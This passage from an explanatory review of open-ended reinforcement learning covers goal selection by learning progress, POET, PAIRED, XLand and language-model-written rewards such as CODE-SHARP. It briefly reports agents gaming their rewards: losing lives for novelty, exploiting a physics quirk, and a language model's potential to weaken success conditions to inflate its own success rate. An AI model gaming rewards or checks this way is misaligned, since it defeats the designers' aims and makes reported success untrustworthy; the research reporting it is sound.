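Without the even share, the cleaner would practise only with the chair. A rule that favoured goals with low success rates would keep it at the stairs, and one that favoured high success rates would keep it by the door. The even share lets it occasionally check whether an impossible goal has become possible, perhaps because it has since learned something else.

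The formula uses the absolute value of progress so that the agent also practices skills it is forgetting. A single network learns all the skills, so practicing with the chair can make the agent worse at waiting by the door. If its success rate at the door drops from 98% to 88%, progress on that skill is −0.10, and the skill's share of practice rises from 6.7% to about 39%.

Random changes in success rate can also look like progress. Suppose a fourth goal is to meet the cat in the hall, which happens half the time whatever the cleaner does. If the cleaner estimates each success rate from 10 tests, two estimates will typically differ by about 22 percentage points by luck alone, which is more than its real progress with the chair. With 100 tests per estimate, the typical difference falls to 7 points, but the cleaner takes ten times as long to notice real progress. Some agents instead favour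 goals at which they succeed about half the time. They would always rate meeting the cat as an ideal goal, however many tests they ran.

Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, applied learning progress to skill codes, averaging over a window of time to reduce noise. Their agent favours codes whose practice makes the whole set of skills easier to tell apart. In a test with 20 codes, rewarding improvement avoided the collapse that Eysenbach and colleagues saw when their agent favoured codes that already worked. A simulated half-cheetah's skills also became distinguishable earlier than when it practised all codes equally, although this is based on a visual comparison, and equal practice eventually made the skills distinguishable too.

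### Predicting progress on 25,000 goals

Measuring progress gets much harder when there are thousands of goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent 25,000 goals in a text version of IMAGINE's world. Each goal combines an instruction with the objects available, and 80% are impossible because a necessary object is missing. Growing a lion, for example, requires water, because the agent needs water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores and herbivores to grow carnivores. Only 0.1% of the goals, about 25, involve growing a carnivore.

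If the agent divided 500,000 episodes evenly among 25,000 goals, it would try each goal 20 times, which is too few to measure a success rate and how it changes. Earlier researchers often avoided this problem by grouping similar goals and tracking one success rate per group, but then a person has to know which goals belong together.

MAGELLAN learns to predict the success rates. The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters, which reads the situation and picks actions. A separately trained copy reads a goal and estimates the probability $C_\theta(g)$ that the agent would achieve it. This copy trains on the agent's recent successes and failures, and because it represents similar goals in similar ways, the result of one attempt also changes its estimates for related goals. The program keeps old versions of the copy's parameters, $\theta$, and calculates progress by comparing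 predictions:

$$\widehat{LP}_t(g)=\big|C_{\theta_t}(g)-C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of updates between the two versions. The estimates come from a record of results, not from the model's own assessment of its performance. Freezing the language model gave poor results, so the estimates also depend on this training. In MAGELLAN the model only estimates success and a fixed rule turns the estimates into choices, unlike in the potion experiment, where most language models kept choosing the same recipe.

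MAGELLAN was the only method without human groupings to achieve at least 90% success on every type of possible goal. A version with human groupings learned faster, partly because people had put all the impossible goals in one group, which the agent could quickly learn to ignore. On goals that the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for human groupings and 53 for tracking each goal separately. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from such small models and controlled conditions to open-ended learning in the real world. The agent didn't invent any of the 25,000 goals.

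### A reward function that moves on

An agent can also do without a list of goals. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, train a series of reward functions, each a neural network that turns what the agent observes into a number. Once a policy has learned to earn the current reward, the program runs it and records the states it visits. It then switches to random actions for a fixed number of steps and records where they lead. The next reward function, $R$, learns to give a value of $a$ to the states just beyond the policy's reach and $-a$ to the ones already visited, by minimising

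$$\underset{\text{visited now}}{\text{average}}\,(R+a)^2+\underset{\text{visited by any skill so far}}{\text{average}}\,(R+a)^2+\underset{\text{just beyond}}{\text{average}}\,(R-a)^2$$

A new policy trains on this reward, with negative values set to zero, and the cycle repeats. Each reward function and its policy make up one skill. The number of skills has no fixed limit, whereas DIAYN requires it to be set in advance.

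The later rewards would be far too hard to learn from scratch. In a maze with a zone where most wrong moves ended the episode, an agent moving at random would have needed about $7\times10^{27}$ episodes to reach the far corner. Meier and Mujika's agent reached it after learning about 40 skills. Each new policy inherited parts of the previous policy's networks and started its episodes by following that policy for a while. When Meier and Mujika removed any one of these aids, the agent got stuck after 19 to 29 reward functions on average.

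They also trained simulated robots to learn 50 skills each, then picked each robot's highest-scoring skill on the usual reward for running. The humanoid's best skill averaged 9,092, and an agent trained directly on that reward needed about 55 million steps to match it. Learning the 50 skills also took practice, so the 55 million steps are not a net saving. For the much simpler half-cheetah, direct training matched the best skill after 340,000 steps.

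With this method, an agent also learned to play part of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. After learning a few hundred skills, it could collect a key, open a door, avoid enemies and visit four rooms. But at first it learned to lose all its lives, because it easily lost lives by acting randomly and the counter on the screen then showed something new. Like Lehman and Stanley's robots in the maze without outer walls, the agent had found a kind of novelty that nobody wanted, and the researchers had to rule it out by cropping the counter from the image. The agent also explored only one of the first room's two exits, because it always built on its latest skill.

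### Going beyond past experience

Many autotelic agents choose goals even closer to what they know than a few random steps would take them. Colas and colleagues note that when an agent draws goals from past states, or from a model trained on them, the goals stay within the range of what it has already encountered. RIG, for example, is unlikely to generate an image of an open drawer if it has only seen the drawer closed.

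Such an agent can still discover things by accident while pursuing familiar goals. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, studied how this happens in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text game with simple physics. They list four sources of discovery:

- failing at one goal and achieving another
- trying random actions
- using one achievement as a stepping stone to the next
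- imagining new goals

They tested the first three. Their agent drew its goals from those it had already achieved, and a program relabelled each attempt with whichever of 14 chosen goals it had met. The hard ones, such as boiling or freezing water, required the agent to get water first. The scores are averages over ten training runs, out of 100:

| Version of the agent | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
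| Basic | 72 | 51 |
| Given the 14 goals, no relabelling | 4 | 0 |
| Relabelling with everything it achieved | 0 | 0 |
| Random actions after each attempt | 80 | 59 |
| Often a second goal after the first | 64 | 38 |
| Both of these | 78 | 55 |
| Both, favouring goals with middling success rates | 87 | 76 |
| Given the 14 goals and 100 impossible ones | 68 | 42 |

Relabelling mattered most, but only if it was selective. An agent that received credit for everything found about 50,000 goals, many of them trivial ways of putting containers inside other containers, and almost never practised the goals that mattered to the researchers, who stopped this version halfway through training. The agent therefore depended on someone else's judgment of which accidental outcomes were worth keeping as goals.

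The agent in the last row chose none of its goals, and most of them were nonsense, such as finding a substance with a made-up name. It still did about as well as the basic agent, with no statistically significant difference between them, which is some evidence against the view that agents need to set their own goals. The impossible goals still made it try different things, and relabelling let it learn from the useful things it did by accident. Choosing goals well did seem to help, as the second-to-last row shows, although the scores on hard goals varied a lot between runs.

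IMAGINE creates new goals by swapping words in sentences. It looks for pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", and treats the differing words as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", even if nobody has ever mentioned growing a plant. Only about 45% of the new sentences describe achievable goals. Others, such as "grow red lamp", are impossible.

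The parent had described growing animals but never plants, which grow only with water in this world. Before IMAGINE started imagining goals, it treated plants like animals when asked to grow them, bringing food and water equally often. Its reward function transferred well enough from animals to plants to reward it only for bringing water, so with practice it brought water more often. Across all the goals that the parent never described, agents that imagined new goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't.

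In control experiments, random strings of known words made the agent explore more, but neither they nor a version of imagination that produced more impossible goals significantly improved its success on the new goals. The benefit of imagination disappeared when the policy took in the whole scene at once instead of processing each object separately, with success at about 15% with imagination and 17% without it. Imagining "grow green tree" therefore helped only because the researchers had built in a way for the agent to apply what it knew about one object to another.

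Language lets an agent set goals outside its past experience, but only by recombining words it already knows. IMAGINE's parent supplied every word and ensured that the objects needed for the chosen goal were in the scene. The world allows only 256 achievable goals, built around three verbs, so the agent would eventually run out of new ones. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) rate IMAGINE's language learning as only preliminary. IMAGINE's designers left out pretrained language models, which would have given it a far larger vocabulary, to study an agent that starts with no knowledge of language.

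## Can new environments widen skills while the reward stays simple?

IMAGINE would run out of goals because its environment offers a limited number of things to do. Some researchers conclude that the environment, rather than the reward, limits what an agent learns. A robot rewarded for moving forward over flat ground soon has nothing left to learn, but with a ditch in its path, it can learn to jump from the same reward. On this view, a designer can leave the reward alone and keep changing the environment.

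### Obstacle courses that grow

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried this with a simulated two-legged walker on courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The walker earned points for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and effort, and lost 100 points if it fell. This rule was the same on every course. POET keeps a population of courses, each with its own walker, which is a small neural network. It starts with one flat course and an untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

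1. Each walker practises on its own course.
2. Every so often, the program copies courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, and randomly changes some of the numbers that describe them, such as the width of the gaps.
3. It discards a new course if the walker's first score there is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours those least like earlier courses. When the population is full, the oldest course drops out.
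4. It also tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The last step can help when a walker is stuck with a poor gait. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along without standing up. A copy placed on a new course with small stumps kept tripping, but eventually learned to stand and jump. A copy of this second walker then returned to the flat course and replaced the shuffler. With further training it scored 349, while the shuffler, given the same amount of training, reached 309 and never stood up.

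To test whether such detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues tried other ways of solving courses that POET had solved. New walkers trained directly on three of these courses reached best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, when a pass was 230. They learned to stop in front of the first big obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. The researchers then trained walkers on a series of courses that led straight from flat ground to the target, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of difficulty, but fell well short on the other two. They also ran POET without transfers, and it solved no courses in the hardest class.

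The first two comparisons give POET an advantage, because the targets were courses it had already solved. They show that detours can lead to skills that direct training misses, but POET might never reach a course that someone else picked. The walkers also tend to be specialists, so much of the variety is spread across the population.

POET also runs out of new courses. Gaps, for example, widen in steps of 0.4 and can't exceed 10. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET later solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. They then replaced the list of numbers describing each course with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground. Mutations can add neurons to this network, so the landscapes can become more and more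 complex.

Wang and colleagues no longer had a list of numbers to compare, so they needed another way to tell whether a course was new. They ranked all the walkers on each course and treated two courses as different if the rankings differed. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but may come first among tall stumps. With these changes, the count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000. They still expect the count to stop rising eventually, because this body can cross only so many landscapes.

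### The best of each kind

POET's transfers build on earlier search methods such as MAP-Elites, which Davidson and colleagues used to generate games. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites as a way to find the best solution of every kind instead of the best overall. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features that should vary, such as height and weight. These features define a grid of cells, and each cell keeps only the fastest robot found for it so far. A heavy robot can therefore stay in the grid even if every light robot is faster.

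Because robots compete only within their cell, MAP-Elites avoids the problem that a single reward usually selects a single corner of the polytope. It can also improve the best result. In a test with networks that recognised patterns on an eight-pixel retina, MAP-Elites found a better network than evolution that selected only for accuracy. The ancestors of successful networks had often come from quite different parts of the grid, much like POET's detours. Mouret and Clune describe these results as preliminary.

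*Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* (2016) used the method to give a simulated six-legged robot about a million behaviours, and *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) used such a map to help a damaged robot find another way to move. But Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that filling a map takes many trials. The user also fixes the kinds of variety in advance by choosing the grid. Once every reachable cell is full, the search can improve the behaviours in the cells but can't add new kinds.

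### Hard but possible mazes

POET's filter relies on score limits that its designers set by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a generator that could learn how hard to make its tasks. Their agent had to find a goal on a grid, and the generator placed the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Random placement rarely produces anything like a maze. A generator rewarded whenever the agent does badly can make the task impossible by walling off the goal.

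Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist is on the generator's side. Both attempt the same layout $\theta$, and the generator's reward is the difference between their returns:

$$\text{regret}(\theta)=U^{\theta}(\pi^A)-U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $U^{\theta}(\pi^A)$ is the antagonist's return and $U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$ the protagonist's. The antagonist also tries to increase the regret, while the protagonist tries to reduce it. Suppose the agents are two vacuum cleaners that earn up to 1 point for reaching a dock, and less the longer they take. The generator arranges the furniture:

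| Layout | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sofa in the way | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long, winding route | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dock walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator gets no reward for the walled-in dock, because the antagonist fails there too. It gets the most reward for the sofa. Once the protagonist has learned to go round the sofa and also scores 0.8, the regret there falls to zero, and the winding route then gives the generator the most reward. The tasks get harder as the protagonist improves, without anyone setting a threshold.

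Dennis and colleagues proved that if the two sides reach an equilibrium, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. In practice, training several agents against one another may never reach an equilibrium. The antagonist's return is also only an estimate of the best possible return, so a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet earns the generator no more reward than an impossible one.

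The trained agents made 50 attempts at each test maze, all designed by a person. On Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for agents whose generator was rewarded for their failures and 0% for those trained on random layouts. On another maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded 18% of the time and the others never did. PAIRED's generator was given no definition of a maze, but it could only move the start, the goal and some blocks around a grid, so its agents learned only to find their way.

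### Opponents

A world can also keep changing because other agents in it are learning. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. At each step, hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. The only other reward was a penalty for straying far outside the arena. Hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. The teams went through six stages:

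| Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

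The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. A quirk in the simulation let agents ride a box by pushing themselves along while holding it under their feet.

This is strong evidence that one fixed reward can produce a series of skills, since the reward doesn't mention boxes or ramps. The skills were less useful outside the game. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same kind of arena. On three, these agents did somewhat better than agents that started from scratch or had trained on a reward for novelty. On the other two, they were slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at keeping track of hidden boxes, and they learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than untrained agents, even though hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled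 with one another to reuse easily. They also describe the game's strategies as "inherently bounded" and doubt that a seventh stage would appear without changes to the environment.

### XLand and AdA

AlphaZero had to train separately for each game it played, as DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) observes. To train one agent for many games, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the rules. A goal in XLand combines simple statements, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "my opponent can't see me". It lists one or more options, each a set of statements that must all be true at once. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

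$$r_g(s)=\max_i\ \min_j\ \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The agent therefore gets 1 point for each step in which at least one option is fully satisfied. The rule is always the same, but each goal turns it into a different reward function. This is multi-goal reinforcement learning in which a program supplies the goals.

About 200 statements, combined into up to three options of three statements each, give more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. This number overstates the variety, because holding a yellow sphere and holding a purple one count as different goals. The agents trained on about 700,000 games. Training on a fixed mixture of tasks didn't work well, so the program kept adjusting the mixture based on the agents' performance.

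The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had never played. Earning some reward doesn't mean it performed well, and Stooke and colleagues describe its behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any one task. It often tried things out until it recognised that it had reached its goal. About 30 minutes of further training could greatly improve its performance on a new task, while training from scratch for the same time often failed completely.

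*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also from DeepMind, introduced the agent AdA and increased the number of possible tasks to more than $10^{40}$. The extra variety came from rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. When the program hid these rules, AdA had to discover them by experiment. During training it usually got several attempts at a task and remembered the earlier ones. On hand-written tasks it hadn't seen before, it adapted within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players, without changing its network's weights.

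One method in AdA's curriculum, related to PAIRED, kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. But when the researchers replaced AdA's memory with a standard recurrent network, which compresses everything it remembers into a fixed set of numbers, the agent failed to adapt despite the varied world and good curriculum. The world was therefore one bottleneck among several, and it eventually limited the agent again if Hughes and colleagues are right that AdA's novelty levels off after about a month of training.

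### Worlds from code and video

More recent systems generate worlds without a fixed list of parts. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes the program for each new environment. The method extends *OMNI* (2023), in which a language model picks tasks that people would find interesting. A program can describe far more than the shape of the ground. But it can also contain a new reward function, so the reward no longer stays the same while the world changes.

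Other researchers train a neural network to act as the world. Genie, from DeepMind, learned to do this from internet videos that didn't record what anyone was pressing or doing. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, it compresses each frame into a list of numbers, $z_t$, and learns a set of controls, $a_t$, that account for how one frame leads to the next. A predictor $F$ then produces the next frame's numbers from the frames and controls so far:

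$$\hat z_{t+1}=F(z_1,\dots,z_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real next frames. Like skill codes, the controls have no meaning at first, but each comes to have a consistent effect, so a person or an agent can use them to play.

The first Genie produced simple 2D games. According to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), Genie 3 turns a written description into a 3D world that responds in real time, at 24 frames per second, and stays coherent for several minutes. Reinforcement learning agents can train inside such models. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) gives the example of DIAMOND, which simulates Atari games, and concludes that learned models can already replace hand-written graphics and physics in visually regular environments. DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) reports a first, preliminary case of an agent learning inside Genie 3, where practice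 in city scenes also improved its performance in natural ones.

Genie 3 generates images but no scores, so SIMA 2 needed another model to judge whether it had completed each task. Genie 3's worlds also stay consistent for only minutes, so an agent can't use them to practise a project that takes hours.

### The choice of task space

Meier and Mujika point out that most open-ended methods require an environment with adjustable parameters, a fixed way of describing tasks, or a game that agents can play against each other. Someone has to build these, and that person's choices limit what agents can learn. More tasks don't remove this limit. An agent could master all $10^{40}$ tasks in AdA's world and still be unable to cook, because none of them involves food. Enhanced POET can generate any landscape, but the agent's task is always to walk across it.

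This is still a looser constraint than a predefined task. Baker and colleagues supplied the boxes and ramps but didn't foresee that seekers would ride the boxes, and Dennis and colleagues didn't have to draw any training mazes. Designers can choose a space of tasks without knowing which skills it will require, so they have to anticipate less than if they wrote a reward for each skill. They still need to include the right objects and features. Environments written in code or learned from video relax this requirement further, but they depend on what the underlying models have learned from people's text and recordings.

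Wang and colleagues, who developed POET, argue that the environment has to change, eventually including the reward function. In their view, no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They suggest that a future version of POET could mutate the reward along with the obstacle course.

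## Can language models write the goals and the reward code?

A random change to a reward function seldom produces a task worth learning, as Davidson and colleagues' damaged games showed. So a program that writes new rewards needs a way to tell worthwhile tasks from pointless ones, and neither novelty nor learning progress is enough. *OMNI* gives the example of an agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly different ways. Every arrangement is new and the agent can improve at each, so it might never try anything else.

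Nobody has a formula for what makes a skill worthwhile or can list the worthwhile skills in a world the agent hasn't explored yet. But people write a great deal about what they find useful, interesting or dull, and language models learn from that writing. *OMNI*, co-written by Lehman and Stanley of novelty search, therefore proposes letting a language model judge which tasks are interesting.

### Four early systems

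Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tried the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. In their system, ELLM, a program describes in words what the agent can see, and a language model reads the description and suggests goals. A second program describes what the agent has just done. If $c$ is that description and $g$ a suggested goal, the reward is

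$$r=\begin{cases}\text{sim}(c,g) & \text{if } \text{sim}(c,g)>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how close two sentences are in meaning and $T$ is a threshold. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode.

About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and possible. With them, the agent unlocked about 6 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, while agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than 3. An agent whose goals and rewards came from hand-written rules about what makes sense in the game unlocked about 9. The language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill.

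*OMNI* combined learning progress with a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting. In a version of Crafter without enemies or hunger, the researchers picked 15 tasks they considered interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The program weighted the tasks by learning progress, then cut the weight of those GPT-3 judged boring to a thousandth. The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone and 3 for random choice. It also learned more of the boring tasks than the agent guided by learning progress alone. But GPT-3 only had to reproduce the researchers' division into interesting and boring, and its prompt contained examples of how to choose.

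Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, gave a language model the jobs that a simulated parent and a word-swapping rule had done for IMAGINE. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen. The language model reads the agent's previous attempt and proposes a new goal built from two to four goals the agent has already reached. After the next attempt, it lists up to ten things the agent achieved, with the step at which each happened, and decides which goals to reward. Colas and colleagues object that ELLM can reward only what its describing program can put into words, so whoever builds that program must know in advance roughly what the agent might do. LMA3 avoids this, but in an easy setting, where the kitchen is identical at the start of every episode and the agent doesn't have to generalise to another one.

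*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) involves no training. GPT-4 proposes a task in Minecraft, writes a program to carry it out, and revises the program when the game reports an error. A second copy of GPT-4 decides whether the task is complete. Programs that work go into a library, where later programs can call them. In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as other agents based on language models, and in one of three runs it made a diamond tool. Its overall aim was to discover "as many diverse things as possible", although *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later extension, describes the prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

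| System | Who proposes the goal | Who judges success | What people built |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Language model, at every step | A measure of similarity between sentences | Programs that describe what the agent sees and does |
| OMNI | Language model, choosing from a list; in a later kitchen experiment, writing new tasks | The game; in the kitchen, code from the language model | The list of tasks; in the kitchen, a format for success conditions |
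| LMA3 | Language model, combining earlier goals | Language model, reading a transcript | A text world and worked examples for the prompts |
| Voyager | GPT-4 | A second copy of GPT-4 | Ready-made commands for controlling the character |

### Skills as programs

In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) set out to remove the bottleneck in the last column. They point out that Voyager relies on a library of commands with 13,000 lines of code, and that a different game would need another library. In their system, a language model reads the game's source code and writes skills as short Python programs. A separate, much smaller network then learns to play from scratch, using reinforcement learning on the rewards from those programs. The language model is not used while the agent is acting.

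Each program contains a success condition and an ordered list of requirements. Every requirement comes with an earlier skill that can satisfy it. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood (otherwise: mine wood), stone (otherwise: mine stone) and a crafting table nearby (otherwise: place a table). Mining stone has requirements of its own, including a wood pickaxe. At every step the program works down this hierarchy to find something the agent can do now. If skill $\sigma$ has requirements $c_1, c_2, \dots$ with matching skills $u_1, u_2, \dots$, the active skill in state $s$ is

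$$T(\sigma,s)=\begin{cases}T(u_i,s) & \text{if } c_i \text{ is the first requirement of } \sigma \text{ that } s \text{ fails}\\ \sigma & \text{if } s \text{ meets them all}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has three pieces of wood but no stone, pickaxe or table, and trees and rock are within reach. A table takes two pieces of wood and each pickaxe takes one.

| Wood | Stone | Pickaxe | Table | What is missing, in order | Active skill |
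|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | None | No | Stone, so a wood pickaxe, so a table | Place table |
| 1 | 0 | None | Yes | Stone, so a wood pickaxe | Craft wood pickaxe |
| 0 | 0 | Wood | Yes | Wood | Mine wood |
| 1 | 0 | Wood | Yes | Stone | Mine stone |
| 1 | 1 | Wood | Yes | Nothing | Craft stone pickaxe |

The agent earns a reward each time it completes the active skill. If it already knows the first four steps, only the last is new. The language model's task is also easier, because it has to name only the immediate requirements of a stone pickaxe, and earlier programs cover the rest of the chain.

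The collection of skills grows in rounds:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads the source code, the existing skills, their success rates and earlier failures. It outlines ten new skills, each in a category, such as navigation or crafting, that the program draws at random from a prepared list.
2. **Implement.** The model turns the outlines into Python.
3. **Judge.** The model, with a different prompt, picks at most two candidates. It checks that the code is correct, that the agent has the skills it would need, and that the new skill differs from existing ones.
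4. **Test.** A copy of the agent trains with the candidates added. A candidate enters the collection only if the agent's success rate on it rises by more than 5 percentage points.
5. **Mutate.** The program picks an existing skill, favouring those that often fail, and the model writes five variants with different requirements. The best variant replaces the original if the agent succeeds more often with it.

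The agent then trains on the whole collection before the next round. The fourth step is a simple form of learning progress, and it guards against a judge that accepts too many candidates. The test rejected between 7% and 19% of the candidates the judge had accepted, depending on the environment.

Mutations need no training because the policy receives only the name of the active skill, so a new list of requirements changes the agent's steps but not how it carries out each one. The prompt also forbids the model to alter the success condition, since the model could otherwise raise the success rate by making the condition easier. In the longest experiment, mutation produced about 20 improved skills per run and raised the agent's average success rate on them from 24.3% to 41.0%. One original program sent the agent into a dungeon to fight an orc before it had made a stone sword, and the improved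 version had it make the sword first.

### Extra reward for hard skills

A skill that rarely succeeds gives the agent little to learn from. Practising it more often would help, but every attempt starts with the prerequisites, so the agent would spend most of the extra time on things it can already do. Bornemann and colleagues instead raise the reward as the success rate $\rho$ falls:

$$r=\min\left(\frac{1}{\rho+\epsilon},\,10\right)$$

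Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A skill with a 25% success rate gives a reward of about 4. At 5%, the formula would give almost 20, but the cap limits the reward to 10. A skill that always succeeds still gives about 1, so the agent has some reason to keep performing it.

The program also makes use of rare opportunities. When it chooses the next target, it gives each skill the weight

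$$B=\prod_k\frac{1}{\rho_k+\epsilon}$$

where the product runs over the prerequisites that the current state already satisfies. Suppose the agent manages to collect iron in only 10% of its attempts and now happens to have some. A skill that needs only iron then gets a weight of about 10, while one whose satisfied prerequisites always succeed gets about 1. The agent is therefore likely to practise with the iron while it has it.

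### What the agents learned

Bornemann and colleagues compared CODE-SHARP with ELLM and OMNI in three environments. Craftax-Classic is a faster version of Crafter. XLand-MiniGrid is a grid of rooms where the rules for combining objects change every episode. AI2-THOR is the realistic kitchen simulator from OMNI's later experiment. They also tested a "flat" version of their own skills, in which each program had to spell out the entire chain of steps. The table gives the median success rate over each environment's list of achievements, with the mean in brackets:

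| Environment | CODE-SHARP | Flat version | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic (22 achievements) | 94.8% (67.2%) | 38.9% (44.2%) | 8.1% (39.8%) | 15.8% (39.2%) |
| XLand-MiniGrid (20) | 79.2% (61.6%) | 6.1% (22.8%) | 29.7% (45.4%) | 2.2% (19.3%) |
| AI2-THOR (98) | 66.7% (56.1%) | 33.3% (44.0%) | 0% (22.0%) | 0% (20.1%) |

Agents trained for 100 million steps in each of the first two environments and 2.5 million in the kitchen. CODE-SHARP had 25 rounds of proposals in the first environment, 40 in the second and 100 in the kitchen.

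The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. In Craftax-Classic, CODE-SHARP's median is six times OMNI's, but its mean is only 1.7 times as high. The individual achievements explain why:

| Achievement in Craftax-Classic | CODE-SHARP | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a stone pickaxe | 99.7% | 0% | 77.9% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |
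| Place a plant | 39.8% | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5% | 97.3% | 86.3% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 0% | 85.0% | 0.3% |

CODE-SHARP is far better at long chains of crafting and worse at several short tasks. Faulty rewards may partly explain its results with zombies. In an audit of the skills that got past the judge, 9.6% of those for Craftax-Classic had a wrong success condition, and all of the faulty skills involved killing creatures. The programs counted a creature as dead once it disappeared, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the agent's sight.

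The flat version used the same trained agent, so its lower scores come from the way it represents skills. It can't send the agent back for more wood once the agent has used it up, and the language model made more mistakes when it had to write out a whole chain. In XLand-MiniGrid, where the recipe for a red key is one of 18 possible rules, CODE-SHARP's agent got the key in 37.5% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for the flat version.

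In the kitchen, CODE-SHARP's success rate fell quickly as tasks got longer. It completed 90% of attempts at one-step tasks, 34% at three-step tasks and 7% at tasks with four or more steps. The last figure comes from only six tasks, none of which ELLM or OMNI completed.

### A longer run

The most demanding test was Craftax-Extended, which adds dungeons, mines and other levels below the surface. Bornemann and colleagues ran 100 rounds of proposals and trained the agent for 2 billion steps, which took about three days. The system found about 90 skills per run. To test these skills, the researchers set four projects of 5 to 11 milestones each, none of which the agent had trained on. For each project, a language model wrote a program that called the agent's skills in a suitable order. The researchers compared the results with those of other systems, including an agent trained on the game's own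 rewards and then separately on each project, and a language model that controlled the character directly.

| Project | CODE-SHARP | Game's rewards, then the project | Project only | Language model playing directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 66.5 | 58.1 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Dungeon | 87.4 | 77.1 | 38.2 | 8.0 |
| Mines | 35.6 | 39.2 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Navigation | 12.7 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Average | 50.5 | 47.9 | 12.2 | 6.7 |

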